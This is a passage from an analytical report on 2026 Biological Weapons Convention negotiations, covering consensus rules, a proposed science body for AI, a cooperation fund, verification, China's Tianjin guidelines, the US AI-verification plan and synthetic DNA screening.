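Meyer also adopted a rule, suggested by Canada in December 2025, that an amendment fails if no delegation other than its proposer supports it. The rule speeds up negotiations but rewards states that find allies early. Germany, for example, tried to amend wording from Kazakhstan about an international agency for biological security. No other delegation backed the amendment, so the paragraph was agreed without it. When nearly identical wording came up the next day in another part of the draft, Germany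 tried again, this time with support from other states, including Kazakhstan. Meyer refused because he did not want to set a precedent for reopening agreed text.

The states with the most AI and biotechnology do not lead this drafting. The coordinators CBW Events names for the two 2026 sessions came from countries including Pakistan, India, Peru, the Netherlands, Canada and South Africa, and none came from the United States, China or Russia. By contrast, in the trade talks Steinberg described, officials from the two largest markets did the drafting. In the BWC, the leading states exert influence mainly by proposing amendments and withholding agreement. They probably also affect the first draft, since a chair has little reason to include text that the United States or China is expected to reject.

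### Why 93.5% overstates the progress

The share of text in green or yellow rose from roughly 60% to 75% during the February session. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that 90.6% was green by the second morning in August and 93.5% was green or yellow by the end of the session. If both August figures use the same base, the green-or-yellow share rose by at most three percentage points over the last four days of negotiation.

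These percentages measure the amount of text, not its importance. About three of the 29 pages in the December 2025 draft contained factual or procedural material, such as meeting dates and the names of office-holders. Delegates also agreed on some passages by deleting whatever they disagreed about, or by repeating language from earlier Review Conferences, as they did in August with a paragraph on restricting transfers.

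Meanwhile, Meyer had taken the most divisive questions out of the plenary so that work could continue on other matters. These questions were the role of consensus in the new bodies, the powers of the annual meeting, and economic sanctions. Yellow text was also less secure than it looked. On the first day in August, a delegation objected to the first yellow paragraph he put forward, and others then objected to more, although their own colleagues had accepted the wording in the informal talks.

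The package can fail even when only a few disputes remain. If, for example, five remain and each has a 90% chance of settlement, the chance of settling all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, assuming the chances are independent. They aren't, because states trade concessions across issues. This makes a late deal on everything more likely than the calculation suggests, but it also means that one refusal can undo several bargains.

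### Who could put AI before the science body

Meyer opened the August session by citing reports that researchers had used AI to design new viruses, and he warned of a gap between such capabilities and governments' understanding of them. The BWC has no one responsible for closing that gap. Review Conferences must take account of new science, but they meet only every five years and have many other items on their agendas.

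The planned body combines two older ideas, a forum open to every party and a small expert panel. All parties would belong to a Review Group, while a Reporting Committee would do the more detailed work. Delegates agreed in February 2026 that the committee would have up to 25 experts. Temporary working groups could examine particular subjects.

The Review Group would give every party a way to raise AI, but it would probably meet for only about a day a year, so it matters a great deal who chooses its subjects. The February draft had the Review Conference set the group's "broad themes" by consensus, which would let one state keep AI off the list for five years. Several delegations wanted to remove the words "by consensus", arguing that the Working Group should not tell a Review Conference how to decide. Removing them would change little at first, since Review Conferences already decide by consensus,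 but keeping them would make that practice harder to change. In August delegates agreed on the main paragraph about the Review Group's topics.

Many governments may also prefer not to name AI. Some delegates have argued that the text should be "technology-agnostic", like the convention itself, so that it does not become outdated. But a general theme does not guarantee discussion of AI, and supporters would have to make the case for it again at each stage.

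Temporary working groups offer a faster route. In February, delegates disagreed about whether the annual meeting, as well as a Review Conference, should be able to create one. The draft also let the science body's chair propose a group in writing, which would go ahead unless a party objected. Delegates have since agreed on the paragraph about creating these groups and added that a group may exist "for a specific time".

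The difference between these routes could be several years. Suppose a laboratory publishes an alarming AI result in early 2028. If only a Review Conference can create a group, no group could take up the subject until 2032. If the annual meeting can create one, it could do so in under a year, provided it can agree on its own rules, which it failed to do in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Under the written procedure, a group could convene within months, because delegates have agreed on 60 days' notice, which a group's members may shorten. But a single objection would stop it, and a state whose own companies or laboratories were the subject would have an obvious motive to object.

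Under the approach that gained support in February, governments nominate experts, the science body's chair compiles a list after consulting them, and the Review Conference adopts the list as a package. The chair would therefore have a large say in how many of the 25 experts understood AI models rather than virology or vaccine production. One difficulty is that somebody has to appoint the chair before the conference that creates the body.

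Delegates have long agreed that the experts should serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. In February they agreed to fund the Reporting Committee from assessed contributions, which all parties must pay, so that members would not depend on their own governments for travel money. Many delegations preferred to have the chair choose a replacement when an expert leaves, because letting the nominating state choose would suggest that the seat belonged to that state. The wording they accepted in August has the parties choose the replacement together at an informal meeting.

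Delegates had still not resolved how to handle conflicts of interest in the August discussion. Experts would have to declare them, but delegates could not say what should happen to someone who failed to, or whether the nominating state would share the blame. Such conflicts are a particular problem for AI, because many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that sell them. Guthrie, who has made such declarations himself, thinks the risk to an expert's reputation is a real deterrent.

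Outsiders may find it hard to take part at all. A draft rule in February would have let the science body's chair admit observers, but only if they were citizens of BWC parties. Australia pointed out that some observers would come from organisations such as the World Health Organization, and delegates questioned whether the BWC should dictate the nationality of another organisation's experts. The rule would cause few problems for American or Chinese companies, since both countries are parties, but it would exclude an Israeli AI researcher because Israel is not.

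A narrow definition of biology could also keep AI work out. Iran argued in December 2025 that new biological science with a significant chemical aspect belongs under the Chemical Weapons Convention. CBW Events notes that if the chemical convention's members likewise argued that chemical science with a significant biological aspect belongs under the Biological Weapons Convention, work on the boundary would fall outside both treaties. Some AI design tools would be close to that boundary, especially those that can help design toxins, which both treaties cover.

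Delegates agreed that the Review Group would report to the parties every year and that each Review Conference would receive a five-year compilation. Some delegations had wanted only the five-yearly report. The yearly report is much more useful for AI, because a frontier model can be out of date within months.

### The dispute over where experts come from

Many delegations want the text to call for a fair balance of regions and of men and women among the experts. In February the United States asked to delete any reference to either. On 18 August Niger proposed that the selection of experts should reflect "equitable geographical representation". It preferred "representation" to "distribution", and chose "reflecting" over "with due reflection of" so that the balance would be a result and not just an aspiration. Many delegations supported Niger, and only the United States did not join the consensus.

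CBW Events gives no reason for the American position and records no change in it later that week, when delegates agreed on three other paragraphs about the Reporting Committee's composition. The most likely reason is the Trump administration's general opposition to diversity language in UN texts, which would also explain the objection to the wording on gender. The United States may instead have wanted to keep seats for American experts, but nothing in the record supports this.

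The wording could noticeably affect the makeup of a committee of 25. The most common suggestion is to divide the seats among the UN's five regional groups. No one has agreed to an equal split, but it would limit each group to five seats, including the one that contains Western Europe and the United States. Without a regional rule, governments with many well-known specialists would probably win more seats.

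Regional balance might leave the committee short of expertise on the safety of frontier models, because few people outside the United States, China and the United Kingdom have worked on it. This is less of a concern for biological design tools, which come from dozens of countries, so a regionally balanced committee could still include people who build them. Experts from countries that mostly use AI systems rather than build them might also ask different questions, such as whether a safeguard would block ordinary disease research.

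### Why the science body depends on a cooperation fund

The science body is unlikely to be created unless the mechanism for international cooperation and assistance is created with it. In Article X of the BWC, the parties undertake to share equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Many developing countries regard this commitment as what they were promised in return for giving up biological weapons, and a pledge to implement it better was key to the 2022 agreement. If the science body were created alone, these countries would lose their best means of holding richer states to that pledge.

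Delegates have therefore given the two bodies similar structures and put the paragraphs describing them in the same order. The cooperation mechanism would have an Advisory Group open to all parties and a smaller Steering Group. In 2025, delegates broadly accepted that the Steering Group could have up to 20 states. Its members would represent governments, whereas members of the Reporting Committee would serve as individuals.

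Funding is the most contentious issue. Compulsory contributions would make the fund's income predictable, but they would require developing countries to help pay for their own assistance. Donors would accept voluntary contributions more readily, but could also withdraw them more easily. Canada and Sweden had instructions from their capitals to insist on a voluntary fund, and the draft has moved in that direction. In August 2026 India pointed out that the talks had moved from compulsory to voluntary contributions in search of consensus. It asked delegates to balance the need for donors against the question of where the money comes from.

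In August 2026 the United States objected to taking money from donors that are not parties to the BWC. Excluding those donors would affect the European Union, which takes part only as an observer. Every other delegation that spoke in plenary on the second day wanted a wider pool of donors. The Netherlands had said it would be unlikely to contribute on its own if the EU could not. The United States did not explain its concern clearly, and CBW Events thinks US national policy may have changed.

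Donors and recipients also disagree about control of the fund. One proposal in February would have given observer rights in the Steering Group to any party that supplied more than 10% of the fund's annual target, with a threshold of 20% for other donors. Supporters thought donors would give less if they could not watch how the money was spent, while critics thought the proposal would let donors buy influence. These disagreements have little to do with AI, but because of the political link, a dispute over who may donate to a laboratory training project can delay expert advice on AI-designed genomes.

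### The proposed group on verification

The package would also create a working group on compliance and verification, open to any party. It could meet for 20 days a year, or 80 days between Review Conferences. The convention's small secretariat estimated the cost at about $600,000 a year, roughly 30% of the BWC budget. All parties appear to accept that the group should exist. However, it would only discuss verification, and any inspections would need a further agreement.

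States disagree about what verification should cover. In February the United States proposed limiting it to Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy existing ones or divert them to peaceful uses. Other delegations wanted to include further prohibitions, such as the one on helping others acquire weapons, and some wanted to include Article X. Covering Article X could make a refusal to export equipment a compliance question.

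States have long disagreed about whether the results should be legally binding. China wants a binding protocol, and some states say that voluntary verification can never work. Others favour a binding core with voluntary additions. In August the United States again questioned the words "legally-binding", but by the end of the session delegates had agreed almost all the sub-paragraphs on the group's subjects, using language from Article I. The group may also overlap with the science body. Mexico suggested that the group should be able to draw on the science body's findings, which would let AI experts contribute indirectly to the verification debate.

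### Which states hold up the process

CBW Events concluded in February that "just a few delegations" were delaying progress, and in August it named Russia and Iran as the two that had raised objections in recent sessions. Guthrie checked his conclusion against his own conversations with delegates. The great majority supported the overall package, though each could name something they would have left out. This evidence is useful but limited, because he heard only from delegates who chose to talk to him.

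The objections on the record come from more states than those two.

| State | Objection | Reason on record |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Halted the plan for a Special Conference in 2024 | Its own reading of the Working Group's mandate |
| Russia | Prevented substantive annual meetings in 2023, 2024 and 2025 | How observers may take part |
| Iran | Resisted giving some topics priority, and repeatedly proposed amendments that nobody supported | All parts of the mandate deserve equal treatment |
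| United States | Opposed wording on regional and gender balance | None recorded |
| United States | Opposed money from donors that are not parties | None clearly stated |
| Canada and Sweden | Opposed compulsory payments to the cooperation fund | Instructions from their capitals |
| India | Asked for a change to the verification wording | Any arrangement should apply equally to all parties |

The claim is well supported for entire meetings. Russia stopped the Special Conference and the annual debates, and none of the dozen or so delegations that spoke at the 2025 annual meeting explicitly backed it. Russia's motives are less clear. In December 2025 it spoke more often than any other delegation, which Guthrie thought could mean either that it cared about the wording or that it was trying to use up the time. He considers Iran's objections more substantive because Iran has raised the same points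 for years. He also recalls that Iran weakened the outcomes of the 2016 and 2022 Review Conferences by withholding consensus.

The claim explains much less about the text that remains. The United States was alone on regional representation, and no delegation supported it in the plenary exchange on donors. It had co-sponsored the 2024 paper in favour of adopting the two bodies early, so its position appears to have hardened. In August, Iran and the United States both asked for more time on the same compromise about confidence-building, and Meyer joked about the rare agreement between them. Larger groups of states disagree with each other over export restrictions and the powers of the annual meeting, and they would still disagree if Russia and Iran dropped all their objections.

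Russia's objections may also be convenient for other governments. By Bachrach and Baratz's reasoning, a state that privately dislikes a proposal need not object when another state is certain to block it, so counting recorded objections probably understates how many states have doubts. There is no direct evidence that states in the Working Group have stayed silent for this reason.

### The case for and against consensus

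Supporters of consensus say that multilateral cooperation depends on it. The argument has some force in the BWC, which has no power to inspect or punish states. A state that lost a vote on verification could refuse to take part, and the others would then learn little about the country they most wanted to check. Consensus also requires delegates to look for wording that every government can accept, which makes governments more likely to carry out what they agreed.

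Critics reply that consensus has become a veto. Some of the few delegations that pressed hardest for consensus in the verification group have recently blocked agreement. Deadlock also favors governments that are content with a weak convention. They lose nothing when talks fail, so they can wait, while governments that want change have to keep offering concessions.

The collapse of the Ad Hoc Group's negotiations in 2001 supports arguments both for and against majority rule. Under majority rule the group could have carried on, and the parties might by now have had many years of experience with declarations and visits. But the protocol would probably not have covered the United States, which had one of the world's largest biotechnology industries. Non-leading states have most of the votes in the BWC and would seem to gain from majority rule, but they would gain less than it appears because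 they would still need the leading states' money, experts and cooperation.

A recent decision on autonomous weapons shows what consensus can deliver. In October 2026, 163 states at the UN General Assembly called for negotiations on a binding instrument. The next month, the question went to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which includes the main military powers and, like the Biological Weapons Convention, decides by consensus. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the convention's members agreed to spend two years developing an instrument but left open whether it would be binding. The majority got less than it asked for, but the states whose weapons it wants to regulate are still in the talks.

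The case for consensus is weakest for scientific reports. Scientists generally use "consensus" to mean broad agreement, while diplomats use it to mean that nobody objects. Under the diplomatic meaning, one government could remove a finding about AI that most experts accepted, even though the report would impose no obligations. Many of the delegations that wanted consensus reports said in February that they could accept a report that set out the experts' differing views. That would be a sensible compromise, but delegates had not settled the role of consensus in the new bodies when the August session closed.

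If the December session fails, some of the effort may move elsewhere. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process could implode and that states would not repeat the work. CBW Events reports that some delegates have begun to discuss using another forum, and suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons. A science panel under the Protocol could advise on investigations of alleged attacks, but it would have less reason to study AI tools that nobody had yet used in one. Because the Protocol has no equivalent of Article X, the panel would not have to wait for a cooperation fund, but developing countries would lose their current leverage to get one.

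## China's Tianjin guidelines and the US plan for AI verification

China and the United States have each brought a proposal to the BWC. China wants the parties to recognise the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a voluntary set of principles for scientists. The United States wants to use AI to check whether states comply with the convention, an idea that President Donald Trump announced at the UN in September 2025. By early December 2026 the parties had adopted neither. The guidelines were included in the Working Group's draft report, where delegates spent part of the August session arguing over one verb. The United States still had not presented a design for its system at that session.

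### How the guidelines came about

In 2016 China and Pakistan submitted a model code of conduct for biologists, drafted by scholars at Tianjin University, to the BWC's Eighth Review Conference. A follow-up paper came in 2018. The InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a network of science academies, describes in *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* how it and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security then helped the university revise the code, mostly from January 2021. About 20 experts commented on drafts at two online workshops that spring. The drafters also kept in close touch with the Chinese foreign ministry and the US State Department, so the US government knew the text before it went to the BWC's member states.

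The InterAcademy Partnership (IAP) endorsed the Tianjin guidelines in July 2021. It has more than 140 member academies, according to its *Biological Weapons Convention should endorse Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*. However, its steering committee made the decision after an internal review, so the endorsement doesn't mean that each academy approved the text.

China and Pakistan then took the guidelines back to the BWC. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct* (2021) asked the Ninth Review Conference to endorse them and to encourage scientists, institutions and governments to use them voluntarily. It also asked the parties to share their experience in spreading the guidelines and to report the results to the Tenth Review Conference. Wang's South China Morning Post report, *China proposes global code of conduct*, described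 the initiative as part of China's effort to gain a larger role in biosecurity at a time of tension with the United States over the origins of Covid-19.

According to Tianjin University, Pakistan, Brazil, Russia, the Philippines and Cuba urged the conference to endorse the text. The university had an interest in showing wide support, but Brazil and the Philippines do not automatically back China, so the list is fairly persuasive.

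### What the guidelines ask, and what they imply for AI

The ten principles cover ethical standards, laws and norms, responsible conduct, respect for research participants, management of the research process, education and training, dissemination of findings, public engagement, the role of institutions, and international cooperation. They are deliberately general because universities and ministries are supposed to adapt them to their own codes, but nobody checks whether they have.

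None of the ten headings is about AI, but several of the principles apply to people who build biological design tools. Under the principle on managing research, scientists should consider biosecurity at every stage of a project. For a design tool, the early stages include choosing the training data. Brian Hie's team followed this approach when it left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the data for its phage models. Under the principle on dissemination, scientists and journals should weigh the benefits of publication against possible harm. This principle matters more for a freely downloadable design tool than for most papers, because the release can't be undone.

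The guidelines are much less useful for deciding what to do in a particular case. They set no threshold at which a developer should withhold a model, and they don't describe how to test one. They address scientists and research institutions, but an engineer who trains a general-purpose chatbot may not think of herself as doing biological research, even though the chatbot may give biological advice to far more people than any design tool reaches. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *International Guidelines for Biosecurity Ethics* suggests using the guidelines to update existing codes as biology advances, and an AI company could do that without any decision under the BWC.

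### From "endorse" to "acknowledge"

The Ninth Review Conference dropped the endorsement of the Tianjin guidelines in December 2022. CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) lists it among the items that had broad support but were dropped in the search for consensus, along with a database for states that need help after a biological attack and every reference to gender. It does not name an objector. By the last day, when Russia refused the draft's article-by-article review of the convention, negotiators were removing anything that might prevent an agreement. CBW Events' *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) calls the result "consensus by deletion". In those conditions, one quiet objection to the guidelines could have been enough to remove the endorsement.

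The Tianjin guidelines came up again in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the chair circulated that October. Under the draft, the parties would "welcome" the guidelines "as one of the useful models for voluntary use". This wording was already weaker than what China and Pakistan had asked for, and the draft did not specifically ask for reports on how widely institutions had adopted the guidelines.

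On 17 August 2026 the United States proposed deleting the draft's sentence acknowledging the Tianjin guidelines. CBW Events reports that Iran suggested the group "take note" of the guidelines instead. China pointed out that earlier text had used "endorse" and said it could not accept wording weaker than "acknowledge". Russia indicated that it disagreed with the United States. CBW Events records no settlement later in the week.

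| Wording | Who proposed or accepted it | What a state accepts by agreeing to it |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse | China and Pakistan, 2021 | The guidelines are good, and others may cite the parties' approval |
| Welcome | The chair's draft, October 2025 | The guidelines are a positive development, though the state need not support every principle |
| Acknowledge | China's minimum, August 2026 | The guidelines exist and deserve a mention |
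| Take note | Iran, August 2026 | The guidelines exist, with no view on their merit |
| No reference | United States, August 2026 | Nothing |

Only "take note" has something close to an official meaning. The UN General Assembly decided in 2001 that the phrase expresses neither approval nor disapproval. That decision does not govern the BWC, but diplomats usually read the phrase the same way there. "Acknowledge" has no comparable definition and is only slightly more favorable, so its meaning depends largely on the words that follow. A state accepts that the guidelines are useful if it acknowledges them "as one of the useful models", but it accepts almost nothing if it acknowledges only that scientists developed them.

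None of the listed verbs would oblige a state or laboratory to apply the guidelines. Approval by the parties would mainly help people trying to persuade others to adopt them. A science ministry in a country with no biosecurity code could present the text as an agreed international reference, which is easier than defending a document from a Chinese university. People could still promote the guidelines if the reference to them were deleted, and the October 2025 draft separately encouraged states to promote "wider adherence to relevant recognised guidelines". But a government that disliked the Tianjin text could then argue that the BWC had never recognised it.

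CBW Events gives no reason for the American proposal. The United States is unlikely to object to the guidelines' content, since an American university helped write them and the State Department followed the drafting. More likely, the current administration does not want a BWC document to credit a text named after a Chinese city and sponsored by China. The United States may also object to singling out one code among many, although the phrase "one of the useful models" seems meant to address that concern.

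### What the United States has proposed

Trump announced the American plan in his speech to the General Assembly on 23 September 2025. He said his administration would lead an international campaign to make the BWC enforceable, using an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". He linked the plan to the pandemic, which he attributed to "reckless experiments overseas". The passage on biological weapons took less than two minutes of the 58-minute speech.

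The most detailed public account is The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, by Jean Pascal Zanders, a disarmament researcher who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years. He notes that neither the White House nor the State Department published a paper explaining the idea. He also repeats an unconfirmed Geneva rumour that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, pressed for the passage late in the drafting. If true, this would help explain the lack of background papers.

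A month after the speech, the plan was broader. On 22 October the United States (2025) invited the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, to help develop "a suite of trustworthy 21st century tools" for enforcement, verification and implementation. That wording can cover almost any use of AI in biosecurity, not just a verification system, which has to produce evidence about compliance.

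The United States submitted no working paper to the Working Group's December session. Its mission in Geneva briefed several states beforehand, and The Trench reports that attendees left with low expectations. The main event was a lunchtime meeting on 15 December, the only day of that year's annual meeting of the parties. "What exactly is AI?" was one of three discussion questions on the flyer, the United States' *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025).

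Thomas DiNanno, the Under Secretary of State for arms control, gave the main speech. He listed several ways in which AI could support the convention:

- improving the annual declarations that states make as confidence-building measures, and helping governments to gather the information and complete the forms
- flagging research that might be a problem
- helping governments to monitor supply chains, detect an incident early and investigate who was responsible
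- improving the screening of DNA orders

Most of these would help a government implement the convention at home rather than check whether another government complies. DiNanno mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it to AI. Officials from the departments of War, Health and Human Services, and Energy then described uses such as drug development and pandemic monitoring. According to The Trench, the speakers sidestepped a question from a non-governmental organisation about how anyone would establish that AI-assisted verification worked.

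The American interventions on record in 2026 do not describe a system for AI verification, although the February request for narrower verification and the August doubts about "legally-binding" wording would be relevant to any such system. The only working paper that CBW Events listed at the opening of the August session came from Iran and concerned attacks on medical and biological facilities. The CBW Events daily reports on that session mention AI only in connection with the chair's opening remarks.

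### What AI could do for verification

The BWC's secretariat has four permanent or temporary posts for a treaty with nearly 190 parties, and AI can read more material than a staff of that size can. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* gives the fullest description of how an AI verification system might work without inspections.

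The system would start with the declarations, which governments submit in several languages and with varying amounts of detail. A language model could translate them, compare them with those from earlier years and point out omissions. It could then check each declaration against public information, including laws, budgets, procurement notices, patents and scientific papers. Trade data could show whether a country's equipment imports fit the facilities it had declared.

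Next, the system would flag changes, such as a laboratory that usually published ten papers a year on a pathogen suddenly publishing none, or placing unusually large orders for containment equipment. A human analyst would review the flag. If the change still looked odd, a government could ask for an explanation under Article V of the convention, which provides for consultation between parties. The change might have an innocent cause, such as a lost grant or a move to a new building.

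If states ever agreed to inspection visits, AI could also search satellite images for useful places to inspect, or analyse samples to help judge whether someone had engineered a pathogen. The BWC does not give inspectors the right to visit sites or collect samples.

### What AI could not do

The main obstacle to AI verification is that legality under the convention depends on purpose. Better AI analysis of purchasing data can show that a laboratory bought fermenters, but not what its staff intend to make in them. AI might find a document that reveals intent, such as an order from a military commander, but a government with a secret programme is unlikely to put one where the system can read it.

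False alarms would also be a serious problem because secret programmes are rare. Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 laboratories worth watching hide weapons work. A system that flags 90% of those 10 and only 1% of the others would be far better than anyone has demonstrated, but it would still flag about 100 innocent laboratories along with 9 guilty ones. Telling the 9 from the 100 with confidence would probably require access to the sites.

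Filippa Lentzos of King's College London makes a similar point about access in *Statement on Biological Weapons* (2025), which Emma Ohlson of Pace University delivered to the First Committee. Lentzos argues for several layers of verification, from declarations and consultation to on-site assessment when needed. She cites a study by her university and VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation that works on verification, which found that new techniques could strengthen remote monitoring but that no single measure could ensure compliance. She also wants states to agree on the purpose of verification before they choose the tools, the reverse of the order in which the American plan has developed.

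The available data are uneven too. Georgetown Security Studies Review notes that 113 parties submitted declarations in the year covered by the secretariat's 2025 report, and that 74 of them restricted access. That left 39 public declarations, from about a fifth of all parties. Other parties can normally read restricted declarations, so a system run on the parties' behalf could use them if the states concerned agreed. But it would still lack declarations from the parties that submitted none, and the declarations it had would omit any secret facility.

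A system that relied on open sources would tend to flag open countries. It could detect that a British laboratory had stopped publishing, but would see no such change at a military laboratory that had never published. It might flag the United States often, because the country has a large biodefence programme and publishes a great deal about it. Governments could also learn what the system looked for and supply misleading information, which would be much easier than deceiving an inspector on site.

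Trust in the system depends on who controls it. If an American company supplied the model and an American agency ran it, other states could not easily tell whether it treated American facilities the same as theirs, and they might worry about what happened to the data they supplied. *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention* (Annett, Giordano and Melley, 2026) calls for transparency and human oversight and argues that legitimacy depends on multilateral cooperation. The article comes from the National Defense University, a US military institution, but it is not government policy.

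Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests a one-year voluntary pilot that would use available declarations and other public data. States would receive the reasoning behind a flag and have time to reply in writing before anyone took the matter further. This is probably the most realistic version of the idea, since it needs no new powers. Its weakness is that a government that already distrusted the operator could not check the system, because the organisers would publish summaries but not the code or the models. Keeping those secret would, however, make the system harder to fool.

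### An opening or an empty offer

Lucas Fluegel of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace views the American plan favourably, more for its politics than for its technical content. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) argues that experts were wrong to concentrate on whether AI could verify compliance. The United States had resisted binding verification since rejecting the draft protocol in 2001, but its president had now called for the BWC's enforcement. Fluegel wanted delegates to refer to the speech in December and build a dialogue around it, even without concrete proposals.

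He also suggested that the United States might want, in return, to supply American AI tools to poorer countries for medical research and for completing their declarations. This would promote American technology abroad and help meet the Article X commitment to cooperate on peaceful biology. The proposal makes political sense, though a country that relied on a donated American system for its declarations would give the United States a good view of its biological facilities.

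Zanders sees very little significance in much the same facts. He points out that US Under Secretary John Bolton and Secretary of State Hillary Clinton had spoken from the American delegation's seats at earlier BWC meetings, while DiNanno spoke at a side event. He considers the presentations introductory talks about AI with only weak links to the convention.

The two readings differ mainly on whether a shift from verification to practical help is progress. DiNanno's list overlaps with Fluegel's suggestions, particularly on declarations. Fluegel's interpretation would look good if the United States had followed the list with money or software, but it has provided neither, so the sceptical reading fits the record better. The United States accepts that the proposed group on verification should exist, which is some evidence that its attitude to verification has softened since 2001. But the parties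 put verification back on the agenda in 2022, almost three years before Trump's speech, so the AI plan did not cause its return.

Two days after the speech, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the initiative "brilliant" and said Russia was ready to take part, but added that somebody would have to put it in writing, according to VOI's *Kremlin Praises President Trump's Initiative To Stop Biological Weapons Development*. Fakti's *Russia ready to join global biological weapons ban* (2025), relaying Reuters, adds that he saw it as a step towards transparency. Because the plan had no text, his praise did not commit Russia to anything. On the day of the American side event, Russia kept the annual meeting from holding any substantive debate.

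A verification system that automatically flagged laboratories could give Russia more material for its allegations about biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Ukraine and the United States strongly deny. The Arms Control Association's *BWC Review Conference Dispatch* describes how Russia pressed the 2022 conference to pursue those allegations. Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign-policy magazine, is more hopeful. It suggests using Russia's response to separate biological weapons from the war in Ukraine, and recommends finding out whether China would cooperate.

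Given its known position, China has little reason to welcome the US plan. It has long wanted a binding protocol, while the United States has offered tools and continued to question binding language. The speech also linked the plan to the theory that Covid-19 came from a laboratory, which makes China a suspect before discussions start.

The Trench describes the rest of the world's response as silence, apart from a few commentaries. Other states had no details to comment on, and some had reasons to wait. In August, India asked that any verification arrangement be "equal and non-discriminatory". This was not a reply to the AI plan, but it would be difficult to meet that standard with a system owned by one country. Poorer states would probably be more interested in help with declarations than in verification, if the help included training and did not tie them to one supplier.

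### What helped and hurt each proposal

Having a written text seems to have mattered most. The guidelines have survived for five years partly because negotiators could weaken the wording used to support them. When "endorse" failed, the chair could try "welcome", and when that was too strong, delegates could discuss "acknowledge". Nobody could make similar concessions over the AI plan, because it contained no wording to change. Opponents can also try to remove a text, as the American proposal to delete the sentence shows, but they must at least take a position in front of other delegations.

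The comparison is somewhat unfair to the United States, because a voluntary code requires very little of governments, whereas verification could expose their laboratories to suspicion. Other states might have openly resisted a detailed American paper, and it might have disappeared sooner than the guidelines did, but it would still have shown which parts of the plan those states could accept.

Pakistan made China's original code a joint proposal, and Johns Hopkins and IAP made the final text harder to dismiss as Chinese policy, but these partners could not protect it from a change in the American position. The principles that the United States wanted to leave out in 2026 were the same as in 2021, so the sponsor's identity and relations between the two governments probably explain that change better than the content does. Partners might help the United States more, because its proposal depends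 on other states believing that no single government controls the results. An AI system that India, Brazil and the BWC's secretariat had helped to design and test would be easier to trust than an identical one from Washington.

Because of Trump's rank, his speech drew attention that a working paper rarely gets, including a response from the Kremlin within two days. But the officials who negotiate in Geneva need instructions and a text to work from, which a speech does not provide. Much less senior people, mostly academics and disarmament diplomats, advanced the guidelines, and they could keep returning to the same document.

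Even so, China has gained little from a decade of work. Under the consensus rule, it can keep the guidelines under discussion but cannot get them adopted while the United States refuses. Chair Meyer's rule that an amendment needs a second supporter offers limited protection, because the United States could still reject the whole report. In the December session, China could insist on the word "acknowledge" or give up the sentence in return for something it wants more, such as stronger language on a binding instrument. The United States would have to spell out its AI plan before it could trade it for anything.

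## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Synthesis screening means checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, for signs of danger. Screening developed almost entirely outside the BWC. Suppliers began it voluntarily in the late 2000s. ISO later published a standard that covers it, and on 5 November 2026 the United States issued a policy with penalties. American laboratories buy so much synthetic DNA that their government can set conditions for suppliers in other countries without negotiating a treaty.

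### What a supplier checks

A customer usually orders DNA by sending the supplier a file with the sequence. The supplier's software compares the sequence with databases of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. Most orders match nothing of concern and go into production. When part of an order matches, a specialist has to judge whether that part is a concern, because dangerous organisms share many ordinary genes with harmless ones.

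The supplier also checks the customer. For a routine order, this may mean confirming a name, an institution and a delivery address. Drawing on his experience at a DNA company, Gammack explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that when an order is flagged, the supplier looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. People who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests often need pieces of dangerous pathogens, so a match is not proof of bad intent.

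Finally, the supplier fills, delays or refuses the order and keeps a record. Records help investigators trace material after an incident. Reports to the authorities can also show that a customer refused by one supplier has tried another.

### Why AI weakens checks based on lists

Comparing an order with a database works when a dangerous sequence resembles one already catalogued. But a biological design tool can propose a protein that keeps a natural protein's function while its sequence looks quite different, so software that searches only for resemblance may miss it. In computer tests published in *Science* in October 2025, some AI-redesigned sequences got past the software that suppliers were using, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The study did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and screening companies shipped fixes before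 it appeared. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that later tests of the updated software still found differences between tools.

The usual proposal is to screen for what a sequence does instead of what it resembles. This is difficult because scientists do not know what many sequences do. A supplier that flags every sequence whose function is uncertain will delay a lot of harmless research, and one that flags only well-understood functions will have a better list but still depend on one.

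Many screening failures have nothing to do with AI. Zakaria and colleagues cite a test in which researchers ordered from 38 suppliers in the name of a fictitious organisation with no laboratory. Thirty-six suppliers shipped material that should have prompted questions, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the industry's International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). So a supplier can follow a screening protocol and still miss an order it should have questioned.

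### From a voluntary protocol to a funding condition

In 2006 a buyer obtained a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that had not vetted the order properly. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe this as one of the episodes that exposed the weakness of such checks. That December, a US biosecurity advisory board recommended focusing on the point where a digital sequence becomes physical DNA. Over the next few years suppliers started screening orders, partly to prevent misuse and partly to protect their reputations. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) then gave its members a shared screening protocol.

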